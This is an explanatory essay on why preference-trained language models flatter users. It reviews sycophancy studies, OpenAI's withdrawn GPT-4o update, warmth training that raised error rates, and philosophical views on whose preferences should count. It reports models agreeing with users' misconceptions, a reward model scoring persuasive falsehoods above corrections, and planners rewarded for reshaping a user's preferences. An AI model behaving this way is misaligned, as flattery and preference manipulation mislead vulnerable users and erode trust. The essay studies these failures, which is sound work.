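In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined which cues raters reward. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model based on these features correctly predicted which reply people had chosen 71% of the time. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

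Each feature changed a reply's probability of winning by at most about six percentage points. Training with β = 0.1 would turn even a 56 to 44 preference into about 11 to 1 if the replies differed in nothing else. In practice, replies differ in other ways too, and a flattering reply may lose the advantage that raters give to truthful ones.

The researchers also tested how well raters could resist a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose between a reply that explained why the user was wrong and one that convincingly agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

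These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeable reply did not flatter them. They also had no internet access to check the facts. Some presumably shared the misconception, and others were probably persuaded by confident, well-written prose. So the experiment is better evidence that raters mistake persuasiveness for truth than that they like being told they are right.

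The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, had the same weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, the agreeable reply scored higher for 95% of all misconceptions. A correction without an explanation may deserve a lower score because it is less helpful, but it should still score higher than a detailed falsehood.

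### The update that users liked

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how these problems can combine in a real product. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the user ratings it had added are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies.

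A useful signal can change which reply gets the higher total reward. In an invented example, an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.8 on user ratings.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Result at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.70 | Honest, by 20 to 1 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.73 | Flattering, by 1.35 to 1 |

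The main reward still favours honesty and counts for more than twice as much as the user ratings. But the model has gone from being honest almost every time to flattering people more than half the time.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Results on the company's standard tests were good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users in its small trial responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

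The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and a trial that counts their ratings will show an improvement. The testers' doubts were vague, but the testers were judging the model by a different standard.

The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said other changes, including fresher data and the use of the model's memory of past conversations, may also have contributed. To separate the causes, the company would have had to train versions of the model that each included only one of the changes, and publish the results.

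### When warmth costs accuracy

Readers in the empathy experiments preferred warm replies, so a company might reasonably want a warmer model. In principle, a model can sound warmer without changing what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this works. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer while keeping the facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write like the rewritten replies.

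The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The table shows the differences in error rates.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 points |
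| The question and an expression of admiration for the AI | 5.2 points |

Warmth therefore increased errors most when the user was sad or mistaken, and people who turn to a chatbot for comfort may well be both. If Maryam says she feels terrible and asks whether a remedy she has read about will help her sleep, a warm model is more likely to give her wrong information.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, the models' error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm models' replies were somewhat shorter, but this explained little of the difference in error rates. Apart from one small model, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not lost their general abilities. A company that ran only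 those tests could easily miss the problem.

The experiment shows that training a model to have a quality people like can also make it less accurate. It doesn't show that raters caused the errors, because these models learned by imitation, not from ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the errors may arise because people often soften the truth when they want to be kind, and models learn this association from human writing. Raters who reward warmth more than correctness could strengthen that association. The experiment used one way of making models warm, and the researchers don't claim that every method would have the same effect. They suggest that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, might avoid the problem.

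The company may also gain less from warmth than early ratings imply, since its appeal faded in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

### Evidence from 2026

Sharma and colleagues' findings are from 2023, and both the ratings and the models have changed since. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that many earlier studies counted all agreement as sycophancy, although a model should agree with a user who is right. They used an AI grader that first assessed whether the user's claim was sound and then scored how far each reply agreed with it. The grader's judgements matched human experts' about 92% of the time.

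They applied it to three sets of human ratings. The table shows how the reply that people preferred compared with the one they rejected.

| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public using the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, recruited to represent diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

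Raters in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, favoured agreement, but mostly when the user was right. When the user made a sound factual claim, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. When the user made an unsound claim about morals or relationships, the difference was only 3.4 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery.

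They also found that in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points for unsound moral and interpersonal claims, a larger lead than for sound factual claims. Chatbot Arena's raters are members of the public judging answers in their own conversations, so this result fits the earlier worry about letting people rate replies to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable reply did slightly worse for such claims. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the raters' role may not fully explain the different results.

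A weak preference may also be harmful. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, slightly more often than lay readers chose AI prose (57%). At β = 0.1, training on that preference would make a model favor the more agreeable reply by about 35 to 1 if the replies differed in nothing else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so they can't say how much of the preference would remain when replies also differ in other ways that raters care about.

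They did train a small model on AI ratings. They chose 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and had Claude write a grading rubric for each. Nobody mentioned agreement, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric, for example, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also wrote a rubric that rewarded its opposite.

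After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of their replies, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew during training, but it was modest even though the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it. Another 20 values, chosen at random, had mixed effects. A company that replaces human raters with a rubric can therefore sometimes bring back the problem it hoped to avoid.

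Finally, they gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to invite undue agreement. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, which were recent but no longer the newest by the end of 2026. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a short profile of the user raised this rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for the older GPT-4o Mini. Sycophancy therefore persists in some fairly recent models and has almost disappeared from others, at least on this test. The messages were artificial, so the rates don't measure how often the models mislead real users.

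### What preference training gets right

Training on ratings amplifies raters' good judgement as well as their weaknesses. InstructGPT's raters, for instance, preferred its outputs to those of a model more than 100 times its size. This evidence is partly circular, because human ratings were used both to train the model and to evaluate it, but following an instruction instead of ignoring it is a real improvement by almost any standard.

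Sharma and colleagues found that ratings could even reduce sycophancy. They instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions, had it write 4,096 replies to each one, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. The more replies there were to choose from, the more likely the chosen reply was to correct the user. The raters' preference for truth, though unreliable, was strong enough to counteract the instruction to agree. For the hardest misconceptions, however, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

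They also improved the reward model without new ratings by placing a request for truthful answers before each conversation, which made it favour fewer sycophantic replies. It had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. The model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their opinions. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training on human text must have contributed. Reinforcement learning did not remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the ratings strongly favoured honesty.

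## Which preferences deserve to count

Even if a reward model predicted its raters' choices perfectly, a company would still have to decide whose choices it should predict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several levels and over different lengths of time, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about this. Some count the preferences people actually have, while others count the preferences people would have if they knew more. Others defer to experienced judges or use a standard other than preference, such as wellbeing.

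Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI system could aim at and finds a problem with each.

| Aim | What the AI would do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally says | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Intentions | What the user means | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | People choose things that harm them or others |
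| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | An informed person can still want something harmful |
| Interest or wellbeing | What is best for the user | What benefits one person may wrong another |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines this | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel favours the last aim, partly because moral principles can combine the others. For example, an AI could follow a user's directions unless this would harm somebody else. The table has no row for experienced judges. The closest option Gabriel discusses is for an AI to imitate a moral expert, if such a person exists and anyone can reliably identify them.

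Ordinary preference training does not fit neatly into any row either, because a contractor's choice between two replies to Maryam is not her instruction, intention or behaviour.

### Nobody may overrule another person's taste

The economist John Harsanyi defended "preference autonomy", the principle that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences" (*Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, 1977). Like other utilitarians, he judged actions by how much good they do for everyone, but he disagreed with some of them about what is good for a person. Some counted only pleasure. The philosopher G. E. Moore counted states of mind that he thought valuable in themselves, such as the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replied that people want many things besides such states of mind, and he saw no way to prove that they shouldn't.

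His principle leaves little room for paternalism, overriding people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill had already argued against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859) on the practical grounds that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider does, and care more about how their lives go. Both points apply to an AI company, which knows little about Maryam and has millions of other users.

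The principle works well for poems. A reader who enjoys a cheerful imitation of Whitman harms nobody and is unlikely to be wrong about enjoying it. If that reader asks for another, a model that wrote something like Eliot instead would be unhelpful.

Under preference autonomy, the preferences that count for the comforting reply are Maryam's, not the contractor's, so a company can't defend third-party ratings by saying that nobody may overrule the user's taste. Those ratings matter only as far as they predict what users want. Maryam also wants to hear from a person, and fooling her doesn't satisfy that preference. In an essay in the same book as Harsanyi's, the philosopher R. M. Hare argued that frustrating people's desires harms them even if they never find out, as when someone secretly cheats them. On this view, the forum would wrong Maryam if it secretly gave her an AI's message after she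 had asked for a person's, however highly she rated the words.

Counting preferences fairly also means accounting for their strength, which a choice between two replies doesn't record. Harsanyi inferred strength from the risks people take. Suppose someone pays $5 for a one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1,000. At those odds, the ticket is worth buying only if winning matters about 1,000 times as much to them as losing $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the price.

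The same method would work for messages. Suppose Maryam likes the volunteer's message best, the AI's second and silence least. Give silence a value of 0 and the volunteer's message a value of 1. Then offer her either the AI's message for certain or a gamble that brings the volunteer's message with probability p and otherwise silence. If she has no preference between these offers, the AI's message is worth

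p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If p is 0.9, she hardly minds which message she gets, and if p is 0.2, she finds the AI's message only a little better than silence. Such questions would show how strong her preference is, though raters would probably find them tiresome.

Preference autonomy is harder to apply to advice about a quarrel, because people can want an ally against someone else. Harsanyi excluded malice, envy and other antisocial preferences, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. But most people who like a supportive reply just want to be in the right, which isn't malicious, so Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't cover that preference. However, if everyone's preferences count, those of the cousin Maryam has quarrelled with count too.

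Harsanyi counted only a person's true preferences, the ones the person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. He distinguished these from manifest preferences, the person's actual preferences, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He understood preference autonomy to mean that a person's preferences must be judged by that person's own standards, which the person can fail to meet.

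### What people would want if they knew more

Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) gives the example of a man with pneumonia who wants drug B because he wrongly thinks it works better than drug A. If he knew the medical facts he would want A, so A is his informed preference. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives a similar example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be unhappy.

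Two other philosophers gave the idea its best-known forms. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly took in the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. Railton's version avoids ruling out a wish for advice just because full information would remove it. If Maryam knew everything, she wouldn't want advice on whether to tell her mother about her brother's debts, because she would already know the answer. But she might well want the real Maryam to get some.

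Informed preference is a good standard for advice about quarrels, because the person asking usually lacks a relevant fact. Maryam might no longer be glad of the reply that took her side if she heard her cousin's account. She may also need to know whether the adviser is flattering her, since people in the earlier experiments often described a flattering AI as fair.

Knowing more doesn't always lead people to choose what feels best. Harsanyi mentions that Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think clearly in torment than not think clearly at all. Harsanyi holds that a patient's considered judgement should settle such matters, whether the patient accepts the drugs or refuses them.

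How much a preference for the comforting reply should count depends on how much people value comfort that rests on a mistake. Like Nozick, Harsanyi thought people want real love and respect, not merely the illusion of them. He held that each person's informed preferences determine how much a pleasure based on a false belief is worth, and presumed it would be worth less than one based on the truth. If Maryam wrongly believes a volunteer wrote the AI's message, the comfort she takes from it still counts, but for less than her blind rating suggests. Her preference counts in full if she knows an AI wrote the message and wants it anyway.

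For poems, it is less clear what information the reader is missing. A reader can look up the Boston newspaper in Eliot's satire and still find the poem dull. Learning to enjoy it probably takes practice, which changes the reader's tastes as well as their knowledge. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues give practising an art form as an example of how people deliberately change what they value (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). They argue that an AI can't work out from informed preferences how to help someone whose values change this way, because the new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones.

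Admiration for difficult poetry isn't always informed either. Harsanyi calls some preferences spurious, such as those of people who pretend to have sophisticated tastes until they no longer know what they really like. Some of the prestige of famous poets may come from such preferences.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

The philosopher David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable because no fully informed person could compare all the lives someone might lead. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, outlines the problem. An adviser would have to live a life to know what it is like from the inside. An adviser who lived several lives in a row would remember the earlier ones during the later ones, and so would not experience the later ones as the actual person would. An adviser who forgot each life before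 starting the next might judge the lives differently at different times, with no neutral position from which to choose between those judgments.

To take a small example, someone with a literature degree can't read a rhyming poem as they would have without the degree. If we could erase the degree from their memory and ask again, we would have two honest opinions, and the trained reader's isn't obviously the only informed one. The trained reader may have forgotten what it was like to enjoy the poem without noticing the clichés.

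Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. First, people may not care what their informed adviser wants. The adviser needs empathy to understand how blunt criticism hurts a person's friends, but a person who lacks empathy may be unmoved by the adviser's wishes. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would. Second, Rosati doubts that such an adviser could exist. Someone would have to change character so completely to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference to others that they would have no stable personality left to prefer either.

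Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible. Rosati's objections also apply only to someone who knows everything about the options, not to someone who knows as much as they are capable of knowing. A company could only use this more modest version anyway, by telling people certain facts and asking whether they still want the same thing. But someone has to choose the facts, and that choice can affect the answer.

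*Against utilitarianism* quotes an objection from David Enoch that applies even to the modest version. We put a fresh battery in a watch so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if people's preferences determine what is good for them, it is unclear why we should correct those preferences before counting them.

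Harsanyi could answer that the man with pneumonia wants to recover, so correcting his choice of drug serves his own aim. That answer works when people want something as a means to something else. It is weaker for poems, which people mostly read for their own sake. A reader's taste in poems can need correcting only if tastes can be right or wrong, and neither Brandt nor Railton wanted to assume that.

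### Writers who preferred a distorted version

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* describes a partial test of how information affects preferences. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs explaining their views on political proposals. An AI model wrote another version from the person's draft, their notes or just a rating of how much they agreed. The writers could edit the AI's version before saying which one they would rather use to explain their opinion. They chose the AI's in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words had.

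Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. The table shows how the AI's version changed readers' impressions, and how acceptable the writers found each kind of change. Both columns use scales from 0 to 100, and 50 is neutral on the acceptability scale.

| Readers' impression | Change with the AI's version | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writing is informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
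| The writing is clear | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| The writing is relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| The writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The writers therefore tended to choose text that made their views look more extreme, although most disliked the idea of AI doing this. On the informed-preference view, their choice should count only if they would still make it after learning that the text had this effect.

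The researchers tested this by warning some of a new group of 669 writers. One warning said that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. Writers who saw it had to acknowledge it before editing the AI's version and again before choosing between versions. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's version or preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain the preference.

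That conclusion is a little too strong. A writer can believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still think the paragraph on the screen is accurate. Also, fewer than 200 writers received each kind of warning, so the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points. A better test would show writers how readers had judged both their paragraphs and then ask them to choose again.

Another experiment suggests that many of them would keep the AI's version even then. The researchers had the AI write ten versions of each paragraph and used two reward models, trained on readers' ratings, to pick the one that best matched how extreme the writer's own text would seem. This reduced the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% without the correction. The corrected versions also made them seem less confident, less clear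 and less knowledgeable. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find them more confident (a correlation of 0.60), so it was hard to reduce one impression without reducing the other.

Some writers may therefore have accepted a little exaggeration in order to sound confident, and a well-informed person could make the same choice. But the exaggeration also affects readers. In a further experiment with 7,996 people, AI versions that greatly changed how the writer came across shifted readers' opinions 2.87 points more than the writers' own paragraphs did. AI versions that changed it only slightly had no clear advantage. Readers who were persuaded by false conviction can reasonably complain, even if the writer knew about it and approved.

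### Judges with more experience

Instead of informing every user, a company could ask people who already know a great deal. David Hume made the classic case for deferring to such judges in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepts that beauty is a matter of feeling, and that feelings can't be true or false, but he thinks it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal. His standard is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, notice fine details, have practice, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. This late essay is only one part of his theory of beauty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*.

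Lay readers in a blind experiment meet few of these conditions. They can't favour an author whose name they don't know, but most of Porter and Machery's participants rarely read poetry, and they had little time to study each poem. Hume thought even a good critic should read a work more than once, because the first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought" and some showy kinds of beauty please at first but soon become tiresome. Researchers could easily test whether AI poems lose their appeal in this way by asking people to rate AI and human poems after the first reading and again after the fifth.

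Hume illustrates attention to detail with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel and think it is good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The clichés in prompted AI prose are a bit like the key, because they were in the text, and trained readers marked it down for them while lay readers did not. Finding the key showed that the relatives had tasted accurately, but not that leather or iron makes wine worse. Similarly, software can confirm that a passage contains clichés, but not that a reader who enjoys them is mistaken.

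Hume also thought that people could prefer different works without any of them being wrong. A person might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and some people like comedy best while others like tragedy. A model trained according to Hume's view would therefore be trained to write good poems of many kinds, rather than to give everyone the critics' favourite.

Mill proposed a simpler test in *Utilitarianism* (1861). One pleasure is better than another if all or almost all the people who have experienced both prefer it, and not because they feel a duty to. Trained readers have presumably experienced both simple and difficult writing. They preferred the human passages to prompted AI prose in most of their choices, but not in almost all of them, and they preferred the fine-tuned models' prose to the human passages by a smaller majority. So Mill's test doesn't clearly settle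 whether either kind of AI prose is better or worse than the human passages.

The test also works only if people who know both pleasures can still enjoy both. Mill recognised that people can lose the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures, and used this to explain why some give them up. He paid less attention to the possibility that education spoils simple pleasures. A trained reader who winces at every cliché may be a poor judge of how much pleasure a rhyming poem can give.

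Suitable judges of the comforting reply would be people who have turned to both an AI and a person when in real distress. The short experiments by Shi and colleagues gave each participant only one partner, so they don't provide that comparison. A counsellor could judge the wording, but would have to do so from Maryam's position. Hume similarly says that a critic must judge a speech from the standpoint of its intended audience.

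Experienced judges have a stronger claim to be trusted on advice than on poetry, because other people can sometimes check an adviser's expertise by its results but can't check a literary critic's that way. If a sleep specialist's patients sleep better, that is a reason to trust the specialist over a lay rater, even about advice that sounds unfriendly.

### Whose taste is trained taste?

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that trained taste deserves such authority. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys of more than 1,200 people in France to argue that taste depends heavily on class and education. People with little schooling tended to say that a sunset would make a beautiful photograph, while people with more schooling were more likely to see beauty in an unpromising subject, such as cabbages. Preferences for Bach or "The Blue Danube" also varied with social position. Bourdieu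 thought that such tastes help people set themselves apart from everyone else.

If Bourdieu was right, a company that trained a model on the choices of creative writing graduates would be teaching it the tastes of one social group. But showing where a taste comes from doesn't show that it is mistaken. People also learn to recognise a good legal argument at expensive universities. Bourdieu's evidence is a good reason to ask trained readers what they notice and why it matters, instead of just counting their votes.

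In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why anyone else should care what ideal critics like, even if the critics are right. A reader who enjoys the rhyming poem and not Eliot may seem to have no reason to care that critics enjoy Eliot. Levinson answers that some works have moved people across many generations and cultures, and that good critics are those best able to appreciate these works. Their enthusiasm for another work is therefore a sign that it, too, can give an unusually rewarding experience.

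This gives the reader a reason to try Eliot, perhaps with some help. The reason is weaker for someone who wants to relax for ten minutes before bed, and it gives no one a reason to pretend to enjoy the poem. Levinson's argument supports a model sometimes suggesting a more demanding poem, but not refusing to write the easy one.

### Wellbeing and the standards of a role

By analogy with Enoch's watch, preferences may be a way of finding out about something else, such as wellbeing. Gabriel notes that most accounts of wellbeing include health, security, education, relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth, and that people disagree about these less than about most values. He thinks wellbeing sets a rough limit on what AI may do, because an AI that respects people's interests won't help them harm themselves.

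For Maryam, this means asking whether the comforting reply helps her sleep and stay close to other people. The trials described earlier give little sign that warm conversations or personal advice from an AI improve wellbeing for long. For the poem, wellbeing hardly distinguishes Eliot from an imitation, since a few minutes with either will seldom change anyone's life. For the quarrel, the question is whether the cousins are still speaking a year later. But what is good for one cousin may be unfair to the other, as in Gabriel's example of a theft that benefits the thief.

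Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards of the role it plays, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should help set those standards. They think much preference training already works this way, though researchers describe it differently. InstructGPT's contractors judged how well a reply followed the instructions and whether it was helpful, truthful and harmless, rather than saying which reply they would like to receive. Philosophers would call this a judgement of goodness of a kind, because it concerns whether the reply is a good answer to the question, which it can be without being good for the person who asked.

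A company that treats ratings as evidence about a standard can conclude that some raters are wrong, which would make little sense if its aim were to satisfy their preferences. It can then give more weight to people who understand the standard, or to people whom a mistake would hurt. For judgements about harmful text, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the groups most likely to suffer the harm, partly because these people tend to know more about it.

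They also give an example about fiction. Most users might say that they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should produce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, however many readers want the stories. Likewise, both lay and trained readers liked the prose of models trained on living authors' books, but that doesn't settle whether those authors have a fair complaint.

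The standards of a role give fairly specific guidance on the comforting reply and the quarrel. A good counsellor doesn't claim to share a grief they have never felt, and often asks a question before giving advice. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant respects the values behind a request as well as the request, and might dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person understand it without pretending to know which option is best. Maryam's question about the debts seems to involve such a choice.

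For the poem, the answer depends on the role the reader has asked the AI to play. Someone writing a birthday card verse should aim to please, while an editor should point out a clichéd line. The writers in the opinion study had asked for something like an editor, and a good editor makes a paragraph clearer without making its author sound more extreme. The AI's versions were flawed by that standard, even though the writers preferred them.

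The obvious objection is that someone has to decide what makes a good counsellor or editor, and that decision also depends on preferences. Counsellors themselves disagree about how much advice to give, and the role of a general AI assistant is too new to have settled standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't give a definitive list of standards and think society will have to agree on one.

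Still, a preference about how advisers should behave is different from a preference between two replies. Maryam can want advisers to be honest and still enjoy some flattery tonight. When people set a standard in advance, they don't know whether they will be the one asking for advice or the cousin, so they have a reason to consider both. Setting standards this way would be slow, and powerful groups could dominate the process. Comparing replies may be good enough for simpler tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward models can work well for tasks like planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against comfort.

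### Where the views agree and conflict

The table shows how each view applies to three texts that tend to get high ratings. The comforting reply implies that its writer shares Maryam's feelings, and the advice takes her side against her cousin.

| What counts | Comforting reply | Simple rhyming poem | Advice on the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | Acceptable if she wants it, but not if she asked for a person | Good if the reader likes it | Acceptable to her, but her cousin's preferences count too |
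| Informed preferences | Acceptable if she still wants it knowing that an AI wrote it | Good if the reader still likes it after trying other kinds | Acceptable only if she would want it after hearing her cousin's side |
| Experienced judges | Unclear, since few people have relied on both kinds of support | Probably worse than a subtler poem, though people may reasonably enjoy it | Poor, if people who know such quarrels think she needs to hear the other side |
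| Wellbeing | Good if it comforts her without keeping her from other people | Good if the reader enjoys it | Poor if it damages a relationship she needs |
| Standards of the role | Poor, because it claims a feeling that an AI may not have | Good on a birthday card, poor as a model for students | Poor, because it leaves out what she has missed |

The views differ least about the quarrel. Only the actual-preference view gives much support to advice that flatters Maryam, and even that support weakens once her cousin's preferences count. So a company can stop rewarding such advice without first settling the philosophical dispute.

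Hume and Harsanyi also agree that a model may write a simple poem for someone who wants one. They disagree when a person asks for a *good* poem without saying what they mean by good. Hume would consult the critics, while Harsanyi would consult the reader. More ratings wouldn't settle this, because the two could accept all the same data and still disagree about whose ratings matter.

The comforting reply produces the sharpest conflict when knowing that an AI wrote it would make it less comforting. In the experiments by Rubin and colleagues, people felt better after reading AI-written replies if they believed a person had written them. Someone who equated wellbeing with feeling better would have a reason not to mention the AI. Harsanyi and Hare would object that Maryam wants a person's care and isn't getting it. Gabriel's broader account of wellbeing is closer to their view because it includes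 autonomy and real relationships, but it doesn't specify how much comfort those goods are worth to someone who can't sleep.

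## Whose preferences count when the AI has changed them

Suppose Maryam once wanted a person to answer her, then talked to a chatbot every night for a month, and now prefers the chatbot. If a company asks her today whether the month did her good, she will say yes. But the month changed the preferences she uses to judge it, so she might say yes even if the chatbot had only become a habit. Asking experienced judges, as Mill suggested, doesn't avoid this problem, because long experience of AI support may have changed their preferences too.

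Pettigrew (2021) gives an extreme example in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. A person who loves their friends and their volunteer work is firmly opposed to adopting a child. The government wears them down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until they adopt. They come to love the child, and when they learn what the government did, they are glad. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed that steering people's choices is acceptable if they approve afterwards, "as judged by themselves". The government's campaign passes this test, though hardly anyone would call it acceptable.

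A person's later approval of a choice can be misleading even without manipulation. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she did, but that future gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

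An obvious fix is to require approval beforehand as well as afterwards. That would rule out the government's campaign, though Pettigrew thinks the test would still fail in other cases. Requiring prior approval would also rule out many good surprises, since people often turn down things they would have been right to like.

### A decision problem in which preferences move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed reward function scores everything the system does. They add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside situation. The score depends on θ, so the same event can get different scores, and someone has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

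An invented example shows why that decision matters. For three months, Maryam's forum can either have an AI answer her or put her in touch with a volunteer. At first she values human company more. A month of using the AI would reverse this, while talking to the volunteer would leave her preferences unchanged.

| | A month with the AI | A month with the volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Value by her first preferences | 4 | 7 |
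| Value by her preferences after a month of AI use | 9 | 5 |

The forum wants the plan with the higher total, but the totals depend on whose preferences it uses.

| Aim | AI for three months | Volunteer for three months | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy her initial preferences | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | Volunteer |
| Satisfy the preferences she has at each moment | 4 + 9 + 9 = 22 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | AI |
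| Satisfy her final preferences | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 | AI |

Judging each month by the preferences she has at the time rewards the AI for changing her mind. The AI plan scores three points lower in the first month and two points higher in each later month, so it loses 13 to 14 over two months but wins over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible states of mind and no way back to the first. If the changed person's average score can exceed the best the unchanged person could have had, then over a long enough period every optimal plan changes the person. Planning for shorter periods is not a safe fix, because a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose a misleading headline that wins a click now and loses the reader's trust later.

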